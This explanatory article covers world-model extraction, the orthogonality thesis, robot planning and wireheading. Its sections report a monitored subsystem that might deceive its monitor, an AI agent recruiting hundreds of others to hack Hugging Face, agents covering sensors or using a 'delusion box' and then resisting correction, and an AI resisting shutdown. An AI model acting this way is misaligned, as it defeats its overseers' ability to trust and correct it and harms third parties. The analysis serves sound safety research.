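The error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the depth halves it. For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

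| Agent's success compared with the best possible | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| At least 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An agent that usually fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model, provided that it does reasonably well on goals with enough steps.

The extraction method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the farmer will open the gate halfway on 100 independent evenings. The farmer can bet that the field will be watered on at most 60 of them or on more than 60, and must announce the choice with their first action. The chance of a watered field is 0.7 each evening, so a farmer who wants to win will bet on more than 60. If we repeat the question with higher numbers, the farmer switches to the "at most" bet at 70. Dividing 70 by 100 gives the probability in the farmer's table, which we have inferred from the bets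 alone. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on $\delta$.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the same formula allows an error of nearly 0.005 at depth 101, almost five times the probability itself, even for an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent. Such an agent might never have learned that the transition can happen, which matters if the transition is, for example, a dam collapse.

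### Why one-step goals reveal almost nothing

The theorem provides no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could provide one, because even a perfect policy places no limits on any individual transition probability if the agent cares only about the state immediately after its first action.

For example, the brick-dryer's best choice is to leave the gate shut, because that makes a dry field more likely than any other setting. It would still be his best choice whether the chance of a dry field with the gate shut were 0.99 or 0.2, as long as the other settings had lower chances. We can therefore infer from his choice which action is best for his goal, but not how likely it is to succeed. An agent with a longer task has to compare plans that depend on different probabilities, and its comparisons reveal more about how large those probabilities are.

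Steering does not always require a world model. The brick-dryer steers the field well, but he could have learned to leave the gate shut by trial and error, without ever estimating a probability.

### Tests and extensions

Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on trained agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent, but the recovered models were still accurate. Their average error fell at about the theorem's rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Here $n$ is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average shortfall from the best possible success stayed below 4%. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, but the evidence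 comes from one small environment whose full list of states the experimenters knew.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided their chance of success is more than half of the best possible. This threshold is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two goals always has at least half of the best chance of success, but its choices give no information about which goal is easier.

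Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives, since 60 out of 100 evenings can turn out well in very many ways, but the new proof needs only two alternatives at a time. For example, the farmer can bet either that the field will be watered three evenings in a row or that it won't be watered on a single evening. The first bet has a probability of 0.343 and the second 0.3, so the farmer takes the first. If the first bet requires four evenings in a row, its probability falls to 0.240 and the farmer takes the second. These two choices alone show that the chance of a watered field is between 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the error falls as $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

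The extension to agents that can't see the whole state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it commits to one of the two alternatives.

Cifuentes points out that the result depends on goals that refer to the real states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell the states apart may not need to know anything about them. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent must learn about hidden parts of the world that make no difference to what it can observe. Cifuentes also expects that a penalty for slowness could make the theorem false.

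### Encoding a model and consulting one

All of these theorems start from behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Levine says the same about the 2024 theorem, which doesn't establish how, or even whether, the model is represented inside the agent.

Suppose a hydrologist gives the farmer written instructions for the bets on 100 evenings: if the limit is below 70, bet that the number of watered evenings will be above it, and otherwise bet that the number will be below it. A farmer who follows the sheet passes the test, and an observer can extract the probability of 0.7 from the farmer's choices. The sheet contains the information, but the farmer has never used it to predict what the gate will do. The farmer couldn't use the sheet to solve a new problem, such as whether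 to fetch the key, without understanding where the 70 came from.

The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so a sheet that covered all of them would soon become too long to write. A system of limited size that does well on all of them has to compute its answers, and a stored model is one efficient way to do this. That makes an internal model more plausible in a very general agent, though the theorems don't prove that there is one.

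Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a world model. In *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, they train a second program to read facts about the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity to represent a different position. If the network's next move suits the new position, the network was using the information.

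Richens and colleagues consider this method ambiguous, because the model might be partly in the program that reads the network. Their own method needs neither such a program nor access to the network's internals. But it can underestimate what an agent knows. If an agent has an excellent model but makes mistakes in planning, it will do badly on its goals, and its choices may then reveal little about its model.

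The extracted model can also contain less information than a causal one. The river level and the gauge reading rise and fall together, so an agent can predict both and plan for any goal without knowing that the river moves the gauge rather than the reverse. If someone then jams the needle at "high", the agent needs to know which one moves the other to ignore the gauge. Otherwise, it will shut the gate on a low river and leave the field dry. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

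Both theorems recover the true dynamics because they assume that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues show that if we instead assume the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, right or wrong. For Levine's drone with the faulty map, it would recover the faulty map. In both cases, we have to know what the agent is trying to do, because without further assumptions many different pairs of goals and models fit the same behaviour.

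## Whether the same agent can be given any utility function

The three neighbours at the sluice gate share a table of predictions and a way of comparing settings, and differ only in their utilities. Each does nine multiplications, one for each combination of setting and outcome, so the arithmetic is no harder for the duck-keeper than for the farmer. The utility function is an input to the formula for expected utility, so replacing it changes neither the probabilities nor the method of finding the best action. An agent that predicts and searches well for one goal can therefore do so for another, as long as the new goal assigns a number to each outcome in the agent's world model.

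The AI safety researcher Armstrong notes in *General purpose intelligence* that the same agent can be given any utility function, and that this is trivially true of an AI whose designers write the function into its program. It is less obvious for an agent whose utility function only summarises its preferences, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the agent may have no separate part containing that function to replace.

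Even an agent with a separate utility function may have other parts that depend on that function. Suppose a farmer has learned from experience that having the key to the locked gate is worth 5 and staying at home is worth 2. If we give this farmer the brick-dryer's utilities but leave these estimates unchanged, the farmer will spend the morning fetching a useless key. The farmer's predictions about the gate are still correct, but the estimates used as shortcuts in planning still reflect the old utilities.

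Armstrong has other arguments that cover agents with no utility function to replace. In one, we build an *oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, and connect it to a less capable AI that has the goal we want. The second AI asks the oracle what each action would lead to and takes the best one, so the pair pursues that goal using the oracle's predictions. This works if the oracle can also suggest actions, but if it only evaluates those the second AI thinks of, the pair may miss the best plan.

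Another argument starts from a person with a gun to their head, who will put all their ability into whatever the gunman wants. Armstrong suggests building both roles into one system, in which a simple monitor measures progress towards the goal and punishes the rest of the system for falling short. But the threatened part still cares only about avoiding punishment, so it might deceive the monitor if that were easier than doing the work.

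### Possible, no harder, or equally likely

Bostrom (2012) named the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He claims only that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and says in a footnote that giving a highly intelligent agent a particular goal might not be easy in practice.

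Armstrong defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. His example is AIXI, an agent that works with whatever reward we give it. Since AIXI can't exist in our world, he imagines an equally powerful agent whose goal is to design a real machine that pursues some goal G. If the designer could succeed, a capable real machine with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that even a designer with unlimited time and computing power would fail. That is hard to believe for most goals, but Armstrong says his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that people could build.

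A stronger version of the claim is that wanting an outcome for its own sake need not make an agent worse at bringing it about. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. He claims that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, without needing a twisted or inefficient design. In the same way, a farmer paid to flood the field will work out that the gate should be fully open as easily as the duck-keeper does.

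This stronger version could be false even if Bostrom's is true. For example, an agent might need a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are in order to keep wanting them. If the blind spot also made it worse at planning, the paid agent would outperform it. Yudkowsky accepts that special difficulties of this kind would count against his claim.

Neither version implies that all goals are equally likely to arise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for moving from the claim that any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible to the expectation that the two will be almost unrelated, and argues that this exaggerates the chance of a hostile AI. One of Yudkowsky's own arguments shows how large the gap between possibility and likelihood can be. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and the claim that some possible mind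 has a certain goal is true if even one of them has it. But if exactly one does, the chance of picking it at random is 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>.

Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first human-level AIs with particular methods and aims, which will probably restrict the AIs to a small range of goals. Bostrom doesn't treat all goals as equally likely either, because he thinks an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

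### Goals that the procedure can't use

Some utility functions take too much material, time or computation to evaluate. Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years for an agent to check. If the farmer had to spend twenty years working out the utility of each state of the field, the gate would stay where it was for 60 years. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of a digital description of the whole universe to be zero. SHA-512 is a scrambling function with no known shortcut for getting a chosen result. We couldn't achieve this even if aliens paid us to, so the stronger thesis doesn't imply that an agent who wanted it could.

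Other goals are easy to evaluate but impossible to affect. Suppose a fourth neighbour cares only about whether the sunset is red, which has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 10. Every gate setting then has an expected utility of 3, so the neighbour has no reason to prefer one over another, and even a slight preference about the field would determine the choice. A contradictory goal, such as wanting the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even, has the same effect because every outcome is equally bad.

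An agent may still act on an impossible goal if it doesn't know it is impossible. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would realise that it had to show classical logic is inconsistent, and it could spend its time looking for an inconsistency.

A goal can also conflict with the procedure meant to achieve it. Suppose a landowner wants the field to be watered by someone who has never compared expected utilities. We can add this to the list of outcomes, but an agent that compares expected utilities has already made it impossible, whichever setting it chooses. Yudkowsky similarly excludes the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips, because that goal specifies how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve. In a milder case, an agent that urgently wants to be stupid could start out intelligent,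 but Bostrom points out that it might not stay that way for long.

Finally, the world model may not distinguish the outcomes that the new goal depends on. Suppose a heron-watcher wants the field ankle-deep in water. The half-open gate floods the field to the ankle only when the river is highest, and the fully open gate always floods it to the knee. The heron-watcher should choose the half-open gate, which gives a 0.2 chance of the right depth. But the farmer's table has one column for all floods. If we give that column a utility of 10, the agent opens the gate fully and never gets ankle-deep water.

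According to Yudkowsky, AIXI-tl, a computable approximation of AIXI, can care only about direct functions of what it senses, such as a reward signal. It would be hard, he says, to make it care about creating large diamonds. He doesn't consider this a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, which is that for every goal there is some possible agent that has it, not that every design can have every goal. The limitation does matter if we want to give an existing agent a new goal.

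### Moral facts that motivate any rational mind

Some philosophers think an agent couldn't become highly intelligent and still keep an immoral goal. Suppose some actions are objectively wrong, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover which ones, and nobody can fully understand that an action is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. An agent that became intelligent enough would then stop flooding other people's fields, even if its utility function gave no weight to other people. *The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that moral truths of this kind would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence.

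Another version starts from what it is to be an agent. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being. Armstrong mentions that András Kornai used this argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. If Gewirth's argument is correct, morality limits the goals of any consistent agent, including one that has never thought about ethics.

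Bostrom replies that the relevant kind of intelligence is narrower than rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. Bostrom is willing to call this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, an agent could be very good at getting what it wants while lacking whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. It could also understand them but want something else more.

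This reply doesn't depend on its definition of intelligence, though it may seem to, because the agent counts as intelligent whatever its values are. An agent that can predict and plan well enough to fill the world with paperclips will have the same effect on the world whether or not we call it rational.

Yudkowsky adds that a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a policy would lead to. It could predict exactly what people will say about right and wrong without using those predictions as reasons. In the gate procedure, for example, adding the sentence "flooding the field is wrong" to the duck-keeper's world model changes neither the probabilities in the table nor the duck-keeper's utilities, so the gate stays fully open. The sentence could affect the choice only if another step turned moral beliefs into utilities, and the procedure has no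 such step.

A defender of the objection could answer that a highly intelligent agent would add that step itself. The usual response is that the agent would judge the change by its current goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead. It compares how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and usually its current goal would lead to more. In the exceptions, changing the goal leads to more paperclips. For example, the maximiser would agree to the change if a more powerful AI offered to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in exchange and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

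The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't rise above its narrow goal. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the objection denies. The circularity is harmless for an agent whose program we have written and can read, but more serious for one that came out of a training process, since we may not know what would make it revise its goals.

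Häggström says the objection succeeds only if all three of its assumptions about morality are true, and philosophers dispute each of them. He is sceptical of the objection but doesn't rule it out. He also describes a possibility he credits to Armstrong, that if agents change their goals over time, they might settle on one of a limited set of goals. This falls between being able to settle on almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, and being able to settle only on the one that morality requires.

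According to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has taken seriously a similar possibility, that powerful agents with limited computing power might be able to keep only some goals stable as they retrain themselves. This might happen, for example, because a goal about sensory data is easier to check than a goal about the world. The stable goals might not include any that are good for people. This would limit which utility functions such agents could have, but it wouldn't make them moral.

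### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that an agent can combine any goal with skill at achieving it, but they object to how people use this claim to argue that AI threatens humanity. That argument has two premises, that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about *general intelligence*, the full range of human abilities or more, while the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to achieve given goals. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

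Müller and Cannon then try to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, as people do when they decide that something is more important than winning a game, so they doubt that it is compatible with every goal. Instrumental intelligence doesn't have this problem, but a program that is only good at Go has no information about anything except the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that an AI would realise this but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go.

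Häggström replies that the AI can consider all of these thoughts, but that some of them are false when interpreted in terms of its goal. Being turned off would reduce the number of games it wins. If "better" means "leads to more wins", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. An intelligent agent would reject the claim that keeping the promise is better because it is false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of cheese. If "better" has an objective meaning instead, the AI may agree that keeping promises is better and still not care.

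This reply shows that the line isn't arbitrary for an agent that follows the expected-utility procedure. Such an agent pays attention to whatever affects the outcomes it values, including its off switch. It can also think about its own goal, but it will use its current utility function to evaluate the results of changing that goal. Müller and Cannon could still say that human general intelligence doesn't work like this, and that an AI with the same range of abilities might not either. They point out that people reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Häggström thinks this may be because people are unsure what their final goals are. The dispute is then about which kind of agent people will build, which the constructive argument can't settle.

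### Robots that plan towards a picture

Some robots now use a procedure much like the farmer's. *V-JEPA 2 (2025)* describes a video model that turns each image into an array of numbers. After training it, the researchers froze this part and trained a second network to predict how the array changes when a robot arm moves. They used less than 62 hours of recordings, with no rewards and no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. To give the robot a goal, they show it a picture of the result they want. The robot then looks for the actions

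$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \big\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ represents the current image, $s$ is the position of the arm, $P$ is the predicted representation after $T$ actions and $z_g$ represents the goal picture. The vertical bars measure the distance between the two representations. The robot tries random sequences of actions in the model, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, and tries variations on them. It carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

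A new picture changes only $z_g$, so the negative distance acts as a replaceable utility function. The researchers used the same network weights and planning code on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. When the goal was to move the arm to a given position, it came within 4 cm in all three tests. They also set it to grasp objects, to carry them, and to pick them up and place them elsewhere.

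The robot needed help with the longest of these tasks, picking up an object and placing it. Besides the final picture, the researchers supplied one of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination. The robot worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final one for 4. People had therefore worked out the instrumental goals, and the robot only had to plan the movements towards each picture.

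This setup also covers a much smaller range of goals than the orthogonality thesis does, because the user has to be able to make a picture of success. *RoboJEPA (2026)* made its goal pictures by moving the robot through a fixed motion and placing the object in position by hand. The V-JEPA 2 planner also predicts a single future for each plan, without probabilities, so it can't weigh a likely success against a small chance of disaster.

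### Success rates and failures

A picture can match the goal without the task being done. *FeelWorld (2026)* found that a planner using only vision could guide a robot to a position that looked right, but this didn't guarantee a firm grip or a successful insertion. FeelWorld's model also predicts touch, and its planner starts using touch once it predicts contact. With no policy trained for any of the tasks, a real robot attempted each one 40 times. It succeeded 33 times at grasping chips, 35 times at grasping fruit and 30 times at plugging in a USB connector. The camera's view was badly blocked in the USB task, and the success rate there rose from 37.5% to 75%.

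*Touch-JEPA (2026)* makes a similar comparison with V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the vision model. Both planners used the same search settings and controller, and had to grasp an object and lift it at least 10 cm without pressing harder than 8 newtons. The model trained with touch succeeded in 43 of 50 scenes and V-JEPA 2.1 in 27. Only the touch model succeeded in 18 scenes, and only V-JEPA 2.1 in two. In one failure, V-JEPA 2.1 lifted the object 8.2 cm while pressing with 8.9 newtons. A planner can't reliably limit a force that its model doesn't represent well.

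Other researchers changed the robot as well as the goal. *DexLatentWorld (2026)* used one unchanged model in a simulation with grippers that it hadn't seen in training:

| Task | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Stack a cube, starting with it in the gripper | 10 |
| Move a milk carton, starting with it in the gripper | 10 |
| Push a cube, starting behind it | 8 |
| Get behind a puck and push it | 5 |

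The robot did worst on the task where it had to get into position by itself. Ten trials are also very few. A robot that succeeds three times in four would get ten out of ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten trials.

*World Action Planner (2026)* reports success rates of 70% and 60% on new tasks with a real robot. The researchers first tuned its world model on ten recordings from the same scene, all of them failures. They had to update the model for a new place, but they didn't need any successful examples of the new task. In one case, the model correctly predicted the placing of a purple can that hadn't appeared in the recordings.

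These experiments show that a robot can use the same learned world model and planner for several goals without learning each task separately. However, the goals were all short physical tasks with objects within reach, and the models had learned from recordings of similar movements.

### When goals and skills are trained together

Many systems have no single part that contains the goal. *DexWAC (2026)* trains a world model, a policy and an estimate of how well the task is going together, on 800 expert demonstrations of eight tasks. A written instruction tells the robot which task to do. For a ninth task, the world model's predictions might still be useful, but the policy would have learned to imitate experts at the other eight, and the estimate would be of progress on those eight.

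A system that plans with a world model can still depend on old goals in its search. *PILOT (2026)* starts its search with actions from a trained policy instead of random ones, and breaks long tasks into intermediate pictures generated by a video model. Both methods narrow the search, but if the policy has never learned anything like the new task, the actions it supplies may misdirect the search.

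The goal may also need its own learned component. Chuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicted Futures Are Not Enough*, observe that a predicted video of a finished task doesn't directly specify where a robot should put the object. They trained a component that turns the prediction into a target position and orientation, which a separate controller then follows. The system averaged a 79.69% success rate across five tasks. On a real arm, it stacked cubes in 73.33% of trials, and in 66.67% with distracting objects present. With a target that the controller hadn't seen in training, it placed objects on a plate in 75% of trials. The controller can therefore handle a new target if the learned component identifies it correctly.

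Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions, makes it even harder to choose the agent's utility function. The designers specify a reward, but as Levine points out, the trained agent often doesn't adopt it as its own goal, especially in situations that differ from its training. Retraining the agent with a different reward changes its whole policy, including the skills that the constructive argument holds fixed.

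People and other agents can also redirect some trained agents with an instruction, without changing the network. Levine describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they took it on. Their skills carried over to a goal that no human had set. But an instruction specifies much less than a utility function does. "Water the field" doesn't specify how bad a flood would be compared with a dry field, so the agent has to fill that in from its training.

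## What the utility function is defined over

The instruction "water the field" also leaves open whether the agent should care about the field or about the evidence that someone has watered it. Suppose a gauge in the field reads "dry", "watered" or "flooded" each evening and is always right. One agent applies the farmer's utilities to the field, and another applies them to the reading. Both calculate the same expected utility for each gate setting, so both open the gate halfway and we can't tell them apart.

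Now add a fourth action, which is to leave the gate shut and cover the gauge so that it always reads "watered":

| Action | Utility from the field | Utility from the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | 2 | 2 |
| Half open | 5 | 5 |
| Fully open | −6 | −6 |
| Shut, with the gauge covered | 2 | 10 |

The agent that scores the field still opens the gate halfway. The agent that scores the reading covers the gauge, and the field stays dry four days in five. This agent predicts the dry field as accurately as the other, but its utility function doesn't take the state of the field as an input. If the three gate settings are the default, covering the gauge achieves 1.45 bits of optimisation on the ordering of readings but only 0.76 bits on the ordering of fields.

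If the agent could cover the gauge and also choose a gate setting, every setting would be worth 10. What happened to the field would then depend on how the agent broke ties.

A utility function is *observation-based* if it scores what the agent's sensors report, and *world-based* if it scores the state of the world those reports describe. AIXI's utility function is observation-based because its reward arrives as part of its input.

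### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a general model of the covered gauge. A *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result.

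They considered four agents that choose actions in the same way but have different utility functions. The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is a reward between 0 and 1, which is part of its observation, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to try using it. If the box exists with probability $P$, using it is worth at least $P$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent can earn without the box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and possibly at lower values. If we rescale the farmer's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the half-open gate earns 0.75, so the threshold is 0.8.

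The goal-seeking agent gets utility from reaching a goal once, and that utility halves with every step of delay. Since its goal is a condition on its observations, it can use the box to produce the shortest sequence that meets the condition. If this takes three steps and reaching the goal without the box takes six, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for every observation it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to produce predictable observations.

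The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, so it won't use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to the real world. But getting a field watered isn't its goal either, so its design is little help to someone who needs that done.

Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these results are informal arguments more than full proofs. They also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case where the only alternative program earns no reward, a reinforcement-learning agent that has set its box to report 1 receives full reward for exactly as long as its own program survives. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. Similarly, an agent that had covered the gauge would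 have a reason to stop anyone from uncovering it.

### Scoring a model of the world

One response is to define the utility function over the whole history of actions and observations, so that it can penalise covering the gauge. The post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty. For example, an agent that loses utility for covering the gauge could pour a bucket of water over it instead.

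Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first finds the model $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the model's prior probability, which is higher for shorter models. The agent then considers each sequence $z$ of hidden states that the world might have gone through, scores it, and averages the scores:

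$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Suppose the history shows that the agent covered the gauge while the gate was shut, and that the gauge then read "watered". According to a good model, a covered gauge gives this reading whether the field is dry or watered, so the reading is no evidence about the field. The probabilities stay at 0.8 for dry and 0.2 for watered, which gives a utility of 2. The same reading from an uncovered gauge would give 10. The agent still calculates its utility from its history, but the score for a reading now depends on how the agent obtained it.

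In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the agent sees two of three on-off variables and earns utility by matching the third. The variables follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent could overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss the next disruption and lose track of the hidden variable. In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. It succeeds 87.5% of the time if it watches the variable and 50% if it overwrites its observations.

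Both agents avoid deluding themselves because they need observations to make later choices. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose this reason to keep its sensors working. The same is true of a farmer with no decisions left. If covering the gauge didn't involve shutting the gate, the farmer could open the gate halfway, cover the gauge and still expect 5, so covering it would make no difference.

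Hibbard's examples don't prove that all agents of this kind avoid self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general argument for utility functions that depend only on the inner state of the world, though Hibbard considers these different in spirit from his own. The paper also identifies the danger that an agent that learns its utility function from evidence might tamper with the evidence so that it points to one that is easier to satisfy.

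The post on AIXI replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ that depends on the program $q$ representing the world and on the agent's actions. Together, the program and the actions determine everything that happens, including what the agent can't see. The post claims that this removes the danger of self-delusion. But the utility function must then be able to identify a watered field inside any program that could produce one.

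A utility function over endless courses of events can also make an agent delay forever. In the post's example, an agent gets a utility of $1 - 1/n$ if it first takes a certain action at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Acting one step later always gives slightly more utility, so the agent keeps waiting and gets 0. The post avoids this by requiring utility to be continuous, meaning that two courses of action that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also extends AIXI to continuous utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists, but its utility functions still apply to histories of actions and observations.

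### Finding the field inside the model

A model-based utility function is only as reliable as the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He considers such failures much simpler than self-delusion.

Even with an accurate model, the designers have to specify which part of the model the utility function should score. This is easy in chess, where they can write the model themselves. When the agent learns its own model, Hibbard suggests giving it descriptions, images or other specifications to match against the model. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking. If the designers know nothing about the environment, they can't write a specification.

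A specification can also fit a goal the designers didn't intend. Suppose they give the agent records of a hundred evenings and label the ones on which the field was watered. The gauge was right every time, so "the field is watered" and "the gauge reads watered" fit the labels equally well. An agent that takes the gauge reading as its goal will cover the gauge, even though its model represents the field correctly and its designers meant the utility function to be world-based.

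In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard predicts that AI systems will learn models more complex than those in human minds, which would make it difficult for designers to build in safeguards. He also considers utility functions that depend on human values, which an agent could satisfy by changing what people value. To prevent this, he proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another.

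### Ontological crises

The part of the model that the utility function refers to may disappear when the agent learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can now predict more accurately, but it can no longer use its utility function to score the outcomes it predicts.

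Something similar could happen to the farmer if a better model replaced "dry", "watered" and "flooded" with the soil's moisture at every depth. If the surface is wet but the roots are dry, the old utility function doesn't determine whether the field counts as watered, because the old model had no such state.

An observation-based utility function avoids the problem, since the agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents usually care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. He instead looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

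To find a good map, his method also constructs one in the opposite direction, so that each model can imitate the other. For example, the agent can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The method chooses the maps that minimise the total KL divergence between these indirect predictions and the direct ones, for both states and observations.

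De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent wants to stand at the right end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best result from ten runs, each end maps to the same end of the old corridor, and the middle square maps to each of the old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other square has a utility of 0.

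But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new middle square would have a utility of about 0.5. This would reflect uncertainty about what the old goal means in the new corridor, not about where the agent is, since the utility would be the same even if the agent knew it was in the middle. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

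### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a related problem, in which an AI has to act on the values of a person whose model differs from its own. An ontological crisis, by contrast, involves a single agent whose model changes.

Most of what people value are *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. You can want a missing friend to be happy, and not just want to believe that they are, even if you will never find out. But some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy, and it isn't clear what it should do instead.

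If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but its own better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

Asking the person doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice killings the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but people can't predict all the effects, and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Wentworth thinks genetic engineering might not have fitted the model of someone who lived before modern science.

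Watching what people do doesn't settle the matter either. People's choices depend on their estimates and don't show how much they value things those choices don't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

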